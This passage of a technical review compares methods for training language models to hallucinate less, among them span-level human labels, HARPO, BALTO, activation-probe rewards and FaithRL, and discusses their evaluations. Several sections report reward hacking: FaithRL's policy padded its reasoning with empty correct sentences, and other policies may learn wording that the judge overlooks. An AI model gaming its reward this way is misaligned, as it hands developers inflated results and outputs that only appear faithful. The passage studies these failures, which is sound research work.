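In one example, the question is which three gases are most common in the atmosphere. The model's answer opens with an irrelevant definition of the atmosphere. It then correctly lists nitrogen and oxygen but makes a factual error by listing carbon dioxide as the third gas. The missing information is that the third gas is argon.

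Wu and colleagues call the second category factuality, but the workers judged it against the passages, so it is closer to what RAGTruth measures. Workers did not have to check irrelevant text for factual errors, so a false off-topic statement might have only the irrelevance label. To avoid teaching the factuality reward model that such sentences are correct, Wu and colleagues left them out of its training loss.

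The same workers also supplied ordinary preference labels. They compared four answers to each question in all six possible pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65, even though the span task also required workers to correct the answer. For long answers like these, marking errors seems to cost no more than ranking.

### How well the reward models predicted the labels

The reward models were trained on about 2,800 annotated answers. Each is built on Longformer, an encoder designed for long inputs. The factuality model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, and predicts whether each sentence of the answer contains a factual error. In its training data, a sentence counts as wrong if any marked factual error overlaps it, so the exact boundaries of a span matter only when they cross into another sentence.

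| Reward model | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether part of a sentence has an error | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Whether a sentence has an error | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Which of two answers leaves out less | 70.9% |
| Preference | Which of two answers is better overall | 57.2% |

The accuracies of 77.8% and 57.2% come from tasks with different baselines, so the gap between them doesn't show that span labels are far easier to learn from than preferences. Guessing is right 50% of the time on a choice between two answers. On the sentence task, a model that always answered "no error" would be right 55% to 77% of the time, because the factuality model's accuracy and its F1 of 67.5 together imply that between 23% and 45% of the sentences had an error.

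The completeness model is a fairer comparison with the preference model because both choose between two answers. Its 70.9% accuracy supports Wu and colleagues' view that a specific question about an answer is easier to judge than the answer's overall quality. Still, the preference model was only slightly better than chance, so the policy trained on it was a weak baseline.

Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of the factuality model's mistakes. Many were on sentences that heavily rephrased the passages. If the model wrongly flags such sentences, a policy can avoid losing reward by copying from the passages, as Pham and colleagues' policy did. When asked when the French joined the American Revolution, the trained policy began its answer with three sentences taken almost word for word from a passage.

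### What the policy learned

The human evaluation covered 200 test questions, with answers drawn from three training runs. The workers found fewer factual errors in answers from the policy trained with the three fine-grained rewards than in answers from any other model. Preference training also greatly reduced factual errors compared with the initial policy, but increased irrelevance and repetition.

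The automatic scores rank the models in the same order on factuality. The relevance and factuality columns show the share of text in which the reward models predicted no error. The completeness score has no fixed scale, but higher is better.

| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Trained on human answers to all the questions | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
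| Preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

The preference reward achieved about half of the fine-grained policy's factuality gain. However, the score favors the fine-grained policy because it comes from the reward model used to train that policy. Human evaluation confirmed the ranking without using that model, but it wasn't completely independent, since the workers who marked the training data also judged the results. Any error they tended to overlook would be missing from both the training labels and the evaluation.

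The fine-grained policy also outperformed the model trained on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. Writing an answer takes about 15 minutes, so the full set took about 960 hours. The fine-grained policy needed 1,000 written answers and about 2,850 annotated ones, which took roughly 535 hours in total.

People's overall preferences were less clear. They rated the fine-grained policy's answer better than the preference-trained one's on 61 questions (30.5%), worse on 49 (24.5%), and equal on the rest. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur almost 30% of the time. The evidence that the fine-grained policy gives more complete answers is stronger, with 39 wins and 19 losses. Developers can therefore expect fewer errors from this method, but not necessarily answers that people like much better.

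### Which part of the method helped

Wu and colleagues removed each reward in turn and measured the results on the development questions. Without the factuality reward, the share of sentences that the factuality reward model accepted was 0.640, compared with 0.825 with all three rewards and 0.735 for the initial policy. Training with only the other two rewards had therefore made hallucination worse. The policy had learned to answer directly without drawing on the passages, which earns a high relevance reward but leads to unsupported statements.

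The balance between the rewards also has a large effect. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance and tested the resulting policies:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 110 |

With a weight of 0.4, the fine-grained policy scores lower on factuality than the preference-trained one (0.781), so its lead depends on the weights that Wu and colleagues chose. The highest factuality score comes with long answers that take a lot of text from the passages, which not every user wants.

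The comparison with preference training also changes the kind of label, the number of reward models and when each reward arrives, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from locating the errors. Wu and colleagues' other experiment, on toxic language, is better suited to that question.

There, a single automatic scorer, Perspective, rated the text that GPT-2 wrote. One version of the training rewarded the finished text for low toxicity. The other rewarded each sentence by the change in toxicity that it caused:

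reward for sentence j = toxicity before sentence j − toxicity after sentence j

When these sentence rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end. This total equals the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in where in the text the reward is given. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic of four samples. The average score fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards, and the sentence version also improved faster.

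This is good evidence that placing a reward more precisely helps. But Perspective also scored the results, and the texts were at most 48 tokens long. The benefit may also not be the same for hallucinations, because toxicity is often visible in the words themselves, while finding a hallucination usually requires comparing the text with a source.

### Training HARPO's reward model on RAGTruth

The Huawei team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to find hallucinations in RAGTruth's answers and summaries, leaving out the business overviews. The model gets 1 point for output in the right format. If its verdict on the whole response is also correct, it gets a second point or, in the version trained on spans, up to 1 more point for its span-F1.

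On the full RAGTruth test set, the span version led by six points in span-F1, but its response-level F1 was only slightly higher, at 78.1 against 77.4. Its precision was about three points higher and its recall about one point lower.

The response-level gain matters more for the policy, because HARPO's reward depends mainly on whether the reward model flags anything. The span version flags 72% of hallucinated responses and about 6% of clean ones, while the other version flags 73% and about 8%. The difference between the two rates is about 0.65 for both versions, so a policy would probably learn much the same thing from either.

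*HARPO* shows that span labels improve a reward model's spans, but it doesn't show whether they improve the policy, because the team did not train a policy against the response-only version of the reward model. Doing so would take little extra work, since that reward model already exists.

The same reward model also compares pieces of writing. Adding this task lowered its response-level F1 on RAGTruth from 78.4 to 78.1 and raised its agreement with human preferences on another dataset from 57.3% to 59.9%. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, overall quality was much harder to predict than specific errors.

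### Fewer hallucinations without duller writing

A policy can avoid hallucinations by writing as little as possible, so the team also trained on creative writing. The training prompts came from 2,217 RAGTruth summarization examples, 1,452 questions from HaluEval and 3,000 creative-writing requests. Creative requests made up 95% of the mix at the start and 5% at the end. A response could earn the writing reward only if the reward model flagged no span in it.

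The team tested the policies on 831 documents to summarize, from the software company Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, and on 2,556 questions from MultiHopRAG, which require combining several documents. The reward model judged both sets. Scores for creative writing and for difficult general requests came from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark with its own judge. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

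| Training | Summaries flagged | MultiHopRAG answers flagged | Creative writing | Difficult requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training on the hallucination reward alone nearly halved the creative-writing score, and the policy's summaries quickly became shorter. Training on the writing reward alone more than tripled the share of flagged summaries. HARPO reduced flagged MultiHopRAG answers from 84 to 26 and improved both Arena-Hard scores.

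HARPO's advantage over averaging the rewards (linear mixing) is less consistent. HARPO had far fewer flagged summaries (9 against 31) and more than twice the score on difficult requests, but it had more flagged MultiHopRAG answers (26 against 23) and a slightly lower creative-writing score. The last two differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

The rule that withholds the writing reward may not explain the better summaries either. When the team kept that rule but used a fixed mix of creative and source-based prompts, the reward model flagged 4.09% of the summaries, no better than the 3.73% for averaging. HARPO's low rate appeared only when training moved from creative to source-based prompts.

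Reversing the order gave the highest creative-writing score of the three schedules, 34.30, but the reward model flagged 9.64% of the summaries, more than before any training. The policy seems to retain mostly what it was trained on last. If so, a developer who trains a model to avoid hallucinations and then continues with other training could lose the benefit, and should test for hallucinations again at the end.

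The team ran each experiment once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs. All five Qwen models they trained, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, improved on all four measures, which offers some reassurance. For example, the share of flagged summaries fell from 4.93% to 1.56% for Qwen3-8B. Some of the other gains were very small, such as Qwen2.5-3B's rise from 2.33 to 2.66 in creative writing.

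Another weakness of the creative-writing scores is that the reward model learned to compare writing using data from Arena-Hard-v2.0, the same benchmark used to test the policy's writing. The policy's training prompts came from elsewhere, but its reward may have been tuned to the preferences that the test measures.

### When the reward model is also the judge

The larger problem, which the team warns readers about, is that the hallucination rates come from the same reward model used to train the policy. The rate can fall because the policy makes fewer errors, because it makes errors that the reward model misses, or because it avoids harmless phrases that the reward model wrongly flags.

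The reward model made enough errors in testing to make the second and third explanations plausible. It missed 39% of the RAGTruth test summaries that people had marked as hallucinated. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 29 of the 696 clean summaries, or 4.2%. At that rate, a policy that never hallucinated would still get about 35 flags on the 831 test documents, whereas HARPO's policy got nine.

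Some of those 29 summaries may contain real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, and Qwen3-4B's clean summaries may be easier to recognize than those of the 2023 models in RAGTruth. But the policy may also have learned which wording the judge flags. The judge's flag rate of 1.08% is therefore not a good estimate of how many summaries contain an error.

The fall from 7.34% probably includes a real improvement of uncertain size. Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO policy also improved much more when measured by the detector used to choose its training pairs than by FActScore.

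A second reward model trained on the same annotations would make the same mistakes as the first. A detector trained on other data would be a better check, and human judges would be better still. If the true rates were near 7% and 1%, checking 200 summaries from each policy would find about 14 hallucinated ones before training and two after, which is enough to tell the policies apart. At the $3.50 per annotation that Mishra and colleagues paid, having two people check all 400 summaries would cost $2,800.

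### Newer studies with part of the evidence

No study published by late 2026 seems to combine human span labels, a current policy and an independent judge. Dong and colleagues used RAGTruth's human labels and a recent Qwen3 model, but they trained the model to detect hallucinations, not to write answers with fewer of them. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) trains small current models to reason more faithfully, but its rewards come from an automatic model that scores each step.

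Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did the closest work in some respects, in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. They had four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarize news articles and chat conversations, and used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful spans. They then fine-tuned the same models on the nearly 112,000 summaries, without reinforcement learning, to raise the probability of the faithful summaries and lower that of the marked tokens.

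They tried several ways to lower it. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training loss, while unlikelihood training rewards the model for giving probability to anything other than the marked token. If p is the token's current probability and ε is the weight on unfaithful examples, the losses are

gradient ascent: ε × log p

unlikelihood: −ε × log(1 − p)

Both losses fall as p falls, but they behave differently once the token is unlikely. The downward push on the token's logit is ε(1 − p) for gradient ascent and εp for unlikelihood. When p is 0.01, gradient ascent pushes at 99% of its maximum strength and unlikelihood at only 1%. This probably helps explain why Huang and colleagues found unlikelihood training the least sensitive to the choice of ε. They also found it the most effective at improving faithfulness.

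In one conversation, Robert offers to pick up balloons and asks Pam to text him the store's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address". With unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he had asked for it.

Huang and colleagues' comparison with a model trained only on faithful summaries shows that the marked errors helped. They also used three automatic judges. GPT-4o had marked the training data, but AlignScore and BARTScore had no part in the labelling. An experiment like HARPO's could easily use AlignScore and BARTScore too, although neither would replace a human check.

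## Reinforcement learning with rewards from model judges and internal activations

Having one person mark a policy's eight sampled answers to a single prompt would cost $28 at the rate Mishra and colleagues paid their annotators. BALTO, which Li and colleagues designed to penalize only the wrong tokens, avoids this cost by having another language model mark every new answer.

### BALTO's results

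The judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, checks the claims and quotes the incorrect spans in a single response, and a program maps those spans to tokens. Asking for the spans as well as the verdicts increased the judge's running time by only 3%, and the time for each training step by about 1%.

Li and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on RAGTruth, the financial questions in FinLLM-Eval, and ConFiQA. ConFiQA's passages contain deliberately altered facts, so a faithful answer has to follow the passage even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. The baselines include fine-tuning on answers that the judge's model had corrected, DPO on pairs of original and corrected answers, and GRPO with either a yes-or-no reward or the share of supported claims. The last baseline is FSPO, the method from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* that flips the sign of some tokens' advantages.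 All the reinforcement learning methods used the same judge, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of how each method uses the judge's verdicts.

Faithfulness here is the share of answers in which the judge finds no unsupported claim. Informativeness is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same prompt. The Q-Score is the product of the two. Each cell gives faithfulness and then Q-Score, in percent:

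| Model and training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 68.2 / 68.2 | 40.4 / 40.4 | 34.6 / 34.6 |
| 8B, fine-tuning | 71.2 / 48.4 | 56.2 / 37.5 | 48.1 / 34.0 |
| 8B, DPO | 72.8 / 61.2 | 52.4 / 6.1 | 41.4 / 24.9 |
| 8B, GRPO, yes-or-no | 92.8 / 86.8 | 89.8 / 49.9 | 90.2 / 35.3 |
| 8B, GRPO, share of claims | 94.5 / 90.0 | 92.0 / 67.9 | 91.7 / 46.9 |
| 8B, FSPO | 94.8 / 92.2 | 73.1 / 62.1 | 59.4 / 48.7 |
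| 8B, BALTO | 97.5 / 93.8 | 98.4 / 70.0 | 92.5 / 53.6 |
| 4B, none | 80.3 / 80.3 | 62.2 / 62.2 | 57.1 / 57.1 |
| 4B, GRPO, yes-or-no | 97.8 / 94.2 | 89.8 / 19.1 | 82.0 / 19.1 |
| 4B, GRPO, share of claims | 88.0 / 81.7 | 93.1 / 47.4 | 78.2 / 34.1 |
| 4B, FSPO | 95.8 / 94.4 | 87.3 / 50.0 | 77.4 / 33.2 |
| 4B, BALTO | 99.0 / 95.2 | 94.0 / 53.3 | 88.7 / 37.3 |

BALTO has the highest faithfulness in every comparison and the highest Q-Score of any trained model. On average, it beats the best baseline by a modest 3.1 points of faithfulness and 2.7 of Q-Score. On RAGTruth, GRPO with one score per answer raised the 8B model from 40.4% to 92.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on locating the errors.

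The untrained 4B model has a better Q-Score than BALTO on two of the datasets, partly because its answers are compared with themselves, which makes its informativeness 100% by definition. A second sample from the same untrained model would match or exceed the first one's number of claims only somewhat more than half the time. The 8B BALTO model's informativeness of 57.9% on FinLLM-Eval is therefore compatible with no loss of content. The 4B BALTO model's 42.1% does suggest a loss, though a much smaller one than with the yes-or-no reward, which produced an informativeness of 23.3%.

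The judge that supplied the rewards also produced the faithfulness and informativeness scores. Li and colleagues added two measures that do not use this judge. In one, DeepSeek-V3.2 compared pairs of answers for overall quality, and the reinforcement learning baselines beat BALTO less than half the time in 11 of 12 comparisons. Ties seem to count against the baseline, so a baseline with a win rate close to half, such as 46.6%, may not have lost more often than it won.

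The results on the other measure, ConFiQA, are more troubling. A program checks whether each answer matches the altered fact in the passage or the real one, and a score of 50 means the answers match each equally often. BALTO raised the 8B model's score from 70.6 to 80.2, but the 4B model's only from 36.8 to 38.6. The judge rated 99.0% of the 4B model's answers faithful, yet they still matched the real fact more often than the passage's, by about 23 percentage points. The matching rule may be crude, since an answer that mentions both facts does not count as following the passage. But the judge may also be accepting true statements that the passage contradicts.

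Li and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, using the 8B model on FinLLM-Eval:

| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No bonus for supported tokens | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Bonus fixed at 1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Bonus halved | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Bonus doubled | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Penalty on the whole claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
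| 20% of hallucinated tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens penalized | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

The whole-claim version is the most useful for judging span labels, because it changes only the width of the penalty and keeps the claims and the judge the same. Widening the penalty lowered Q-Score by 15 points. The resulting policy also did worse than one trained using GRPO with the share of supported claims as the reward, which doesn't locate errors at all. Under this rule, at least, a developer with loose spans might do better to ignore them and use the share of supported claims. As one would expect from rewarding every true statement, the fixed bonus of 1 led to more claims and to a hallucination in half of the answers.

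### Obeso and colleagues' entity probes

BALTO's judge needs a source document. Without one, a judge has to search the web, which is slow and expensive for every sampled answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a model with web search only to label training data, then trained a detector to predict those labels with little compute.

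Their prompt collection, LongFact++, is about ten times the size of LongFact, an earlier set of 2,280 prompts. Its prompts cover topics, famous people, citations and court cases, and request as many names, dates and numbers as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the entities in each answer, such as people, places, dates and references, and searched for evidence. An entity counts as hallucinated if Claude judged it unsupported or found too little information.

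The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token). The simplest version uses a weighted sum:

probability that token i is hallucinated = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for token i near the end of the network, and training fits the weights w and the constant b. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. This helps with a phrase like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

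On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored a hallucinated entity higher than a supported one 87% of the time, or 90% when training could also adjust the model's own layers. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary, did so 71% of the time. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the better probe detected 72% of hallucinated ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score got too high, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers.

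Claude's labels are noisy. One person agreed with them on 84% of 50 entities. In Wikipedia passages with inserted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if a fifth of the entities in an answer were false, about 44% of the entities Claude flagged would be true.

### Rewards read from a frozen model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, turned this kind of probe into a reward. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their policy is Google's Gemma-3-12B. It learns to repair false claims after making them. The preparation has four steps:

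1. Gemma answered about 21,000 LongFact++ prompts four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice with web search. It judged 22.9% of nearly five million claims unsupported.
2. One probe learned to find claims in Gemma's activations, and another learned to predict whether Gemini would call a claim unsupported.
3. Gemma saw each unsupported claim again and had to keep, retract or correct it. It kept 39.5% of them. Gemini graded the other attempts and found that only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error.
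4. Two more probes learned to predict these grades, one for corrections and one for retractions.

Reinforcement learning then proceeds without Gemini. The policy writes an answer, the first two probes flag suspicious claims, and the policy makes 32 attempts to deal with each claim. The reward for a correction is essentially a probe's estimated probability that it fixes the error. Retractions are easier, so their reward is capped at 0.65 and shrinks if retractions exceed 40% of the attempts. Untrained Gemma also checks that each attempt is readable and specific.

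In one answer, the trained policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. After the flag, it added that it was not aware of such a case in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. Gemini accepted this as a retraction. A full correction would have mentioned that the Commission blocked the merger in 2019.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, an update could raise the reward by changing those activations without making the text better. With the frozen copy, only the text can change the score. The policy could still find wording that the probe wrongly rewards, and Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might lead to this. The frozen copy takes up extra memory, but it is needed only during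 training. Afterwards, the probes worked just as well for choosing between attempts when they read the policy's activations.

#### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations. It uses best-of-32 sampling, in which the system takes the most common of the three actions among 32 attempts and keeps the attempt with the highest probe score. The counts below are averages over three runs, calculated from the figures in Prasad and colleagues' appendix:

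| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After crediting repaired claims and deducting damaged ones | 7.4 | 13 points |

The last row needs careful reading because a repair doesn't delete the false claim. The text continues with something like "actually, let me check that", so a reader still sees 9.6 false claims, about 3.1 of them followed by a successful correction or retraction. The calculation also adds back 0.9 true claims per answer that the policy wrongly withdrew or changed.

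The 35 points come from the rest of the answer, where the model makes fewer false claims after reading a correction in its own text, probably because it has become more cautious. Much of this needs no training. Untrained Gemma with the same flags and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of about 31%, and the trained policy achieved about 57% with a single attempt per claim, so training added roughly 26 points. Without the probes, the trained model gives only the 10% reduction. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the reduction didn't come from saying less.

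The policy also learned to give up flagged claims even when they were true. Before training, Gemma kept between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, but afterwards it kept almost none. This happened because keeping a claim never earns a reward and the reward probes learned only from attempts to repair false claims. About 15% of the flags in the best-of-32 set-up's answers were wrong. Prasad and colleagues found that the problem derailed about 3% of answers. In one, about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy withdrew its claim to know the case and then kept interrupting the answer to repeat this.

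#### The 90-fold saving

Training scored 32,768 attempts per step. Grading 300 steps of attempts with Gemini would cost $344,064 in search fees alone, at $35 per thousand searches. The probes took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which costs about $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU-hour, or about one-ninetieth of the Gemini search fees.

This estimate leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. At the same search price, checking the claims twice in batches of ten would cost about $35,000, and grading about 659,000 attempts would cost about $23,000. With these costs included, the saving for a single run is five- to sixfold. The saving grows if the developer reuses the probes, as they would when trying different settings.

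Gemma can also grade its own attempts with written scores instead of probes, but it does this badly. Choosing among 256 attempts by the untrained model resolved 34% of the correctly flagged claims when the choice was based on the probes, and 22% when it was based on Gemma's written scores. A single attempt resolved 17%. In an earlier version of the project, training on the written scores made the policy hallucinate more. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that its written scores don't reflect.

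All the hallucination counts come from the same Gemini procedure that labelled the training data. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement another judge would confirm.

### Scoring the reasoning

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* found that small models that reason before answering often hallucinate in the reasoning and still get the answer right. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about news articles, 67.4% of its answers were faithful, but only 6% of its reasoning texts were free of unsupported sentences. GRPO with a reward for correct answers made the answers more faithful but the reasoning less faithful. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) similarly reports that, in three search models trained on their final answers, better task performance did not directly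 lead to more faithful reasoning.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* proposes FaithRL, which uses the classifier HHEM-2.1 to compare each sentence of the reasoning with the supplied text. If the final answer is wrong, every reasoning token gets −1. If it is right, supported sentences get +1 and unsupported ones −1. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the model also generates a new continuation from just before it, which gives training two versions that are identical up to that sentence.

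The step rewards led to reward hacking. The policy wrote sentences that were correct but added nothing, collecting +1 for each. FaithRL therefore deducts 0.2 the first time a supported sentence closely repeats an earlier one, 0.4 the next time that same sentence comes back, and so on until the reward reaches zero. A separate penalty discourages repeated strings of words. These are averages over five question-answering datasets for the 1.5B model:

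| Training | Faithful answers | Answer accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without the penalty for uninformative steps | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| FaithRL without the penalty for repeated words | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| FaithRL without the second continuation | 67.2% | 54.3 |

Without the second continuation, the sentence rewards improved faithfulness by only a point over no training. Giving the policy a better alternative from the same starting point seems to matter more than labelling the bad step. The gains were also smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose share of faithful answers rose from 90.1% to 91.5%.

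The evaluation is more independent than BALTO's, because HHEM-2.1 supplied the rewards and a different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the results. Rewards from HHEM-2.1 also worked better than those from the larger, general-purpose Qwen3-8B for all three models tested, so a larger judge isn't always better.

### Model judges in developers' reports

Some released models are also trained with rewards that depend on a model's judgment. *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report, describes a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than those in these experiments. The model's reinforcement learning combines tasks whose answers a program can verify with a "self-critique rubric reward", for which the model evaluates its own outputs. This evaluation is broader than checking each sentence against a source. The medical model Baichuan-M3 is trained with something closer to that check, a penalty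 for false claims. Gemma's poor written verdicts suggest that any self-critique should be tested on factual errors before it is relied on, though a far stronger model may well judge itself better.

### How these rewards compare with human labels

Human labels can be inexpensive in total. Wu and colleagues' span labels cost about $4,700, and the reward models trained on them then scored new answers without further help from people. Prasad and colleagues' model labels probably cost more than ten times as much, but they cover millions of claims, and the searches cost less than a cent per claim. Model labels make it affordable to train on rare kinds of error and to relabel when the policy changes.

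BALTO benefits most from this, since its judge marks the current policy's answers at every step. The probes in *Features as Rewards* are more like a reward model trained on human labels, because they were trained on the model's answers from before reinforcement learning and could go out of date. They showed no clear sign of this by the end of training, when Gemini's grades for the policy's corrections were still rising. If the probes had gone out of date, the team could have bought new labels from Gemini within days, whereas new human labels would have required another round of recruitment and checking.

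BALTO's judge makes the same kinds of mistakes when it produces fresh labels, so the same kinds of false alarm recur at every training step. Human annotators have blind spots too, as the relabelling of RAGTruth showed, but a developer who trains on their labels can still use a strong model as an outside check, whereas *Features as Rewards* had already used Gemini for everything. Human labels don't guarantee such a check, since HARPO trained its reward model on them and then used that model both to train the policy and to grade it.

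## How well span detection carries over to new tasks, domains and models

Niu and colleagues tested their detectors on new sources, but with the same three tasks, labelling rules and six generating models as in the training data. A detector that supplies rewards will usually be applied to text that differs more from its training data. Researchers have measured how well detectors perform when the task, subject, language or generating model changes. Some of these tests score the marked spans and others score only the verdict on the whole response, and a detector can do well on one and badly on the other.

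Many of these tests measure AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated item (a token or a whole response) a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### New tasks

Su and colleagues trained their 7B reasoning detector, RL4HS, on two of RAGTruth's tasks and measured its span-F1 on the third, holding out each task in turn. On every held-out task it beat QwQ-32B, the Qwen3 models and GPT-4o-mini, none of which was trained on RAGTruth. These are weak baselines, averaging between 15 and 34 on the ordinary test, where o3, which this comparison leaves out, averaged 51. Su and colleagues also did not run the same held-out test on a supervised detector, so the experiment shows that some skill carries over, but not whether reinforcement learning helps.

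*HARPO* makes that comparison. Its reward model learned from RAGTruth's answers and summaries, so the business overviews were a new task. The table shows the results on the overviews for four versions of Qwen3-4B. The share of clean overviews flagged is an estimate from the precision and recall:

| Training | Response precision | Response recall | Response F1 | Clean overviews flagged | Span-F1 |
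|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 86.1 | 85.4 | 28% | 38.1 |
| Supervised | 81.6 | 52.3 | 65.1 | 21% | 30.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 91.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 13% | 39.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict and spans | 92.0 | 77.2 | 83.9 | 12% | 47.3 |

Supervised training cut the response-level F1 from 85.4 to 65.1. A detector that flagged every overview would have scored 78.3, because 579 of the 900 contain a hallucination. Yet the supervised model had the best span-F1 of the four on question answering, which it had trained on.

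One possible reason is that only about 32% of the training responses in the other two tasks contain a hallucination, compared with 69% of the overviews. A model trained to copy the annotators' lists for those tasks also learns that most are empty. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it may have changed the model's behavior less.

Reinforcement learning with the span reward also lowered F1 slightly, but it made the reward model more useful on a task the model had never seen. For a reward, the gap between the share of hallucinated responses flagged and the share of clean responses flagged matters more than F1. That gap was 58 percentage points before training, 65 after reinforcement learning and only 31 after supervised training.

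Finding the exact hallucinated words was harder. The span reward raised span-F1 on the overviews to 47.3, but RL4HS scored 60.4 after training on overviews, and o3 scored 55.2 with only a prompt. Some of the shortfall probably comes from labelling rules that a detector can't learn from news articles and web passages, such as treating an empty field in a restaurant's record as unknown.

### New subjects and formats

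The largest drop in span-F1 appears on code. Kovács and colleagues ran LettuceDetect-large, trained on RAGTruth, on 2,015 answers like those a coding agent gives. Its span-F1 was 0.17, compared with 0.59 on RAGTruth, and only 11% of the characters it marked were hallucinated. Their own detector, trained on code and several other kinds of text, scored 0.60.

The new detector is also larger and accepts longer inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. But Kovács and colleagues also trained an encoder on the same mixture, and it scored 0.51 with somewhat fewer parameters than LettuceDetect-large, so most of the gap probably comes from the training data.

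A correct fix to a program usually contains lines that are not in the existing code. In RAGTruth, text with no counterpart in the source is usually hallucinated, so a detector that learned this pattern will mark correct new code as hallucinated. Large prompted models made the same mistake. Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) often marked correct new lines as fabricated, and its span-F1 reached only 0.22 even with a prompt written for code.

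The verdicts on whole answers were hardly more useful. About half of the code answers contain an error, so flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.67. LettuceDetect-large scored 0.68. MiniCheck-7B, a fact-checking model, scored 0.67 with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, the same as flagging every answer. HHEM-2.1, the classifier that supplied FaithRL's rewards, scored 0.63.

Differences in format seem to hinder span detection more than differences in subject matter. Kovács and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the same general prompt for five kinds of evidence. Its span-F1 was 0.60 on research papers, 0.67 on software documentation and 0.66 on Wikipedia pages, but 0.33 on the output of developers' tools and 0.18 on code.

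The test programs behind the score of 0.60 on code come from software projects absent from the training data, but the same procedure inserted the errors in both the training and test data. The score is therefore not itself a transfer result, and it is unknown how well the detector would find mistakes that a coding agent made by itself.

The evidence from finance has a similar gap. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) inserted errors into answers about company reports and trained small models to find and correct them. They scored whether a model detected an error and identified its type, but not whether it marked the error's boundaries correctly. Trained this way, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had an F1 of 97.5 for detecting any error, compared with 90.3 for o3 with only a prompt. Tan and colleagues describe o3 as another name for GPT-4o, which is a different model, so it is not entirely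 clear which one they tested.

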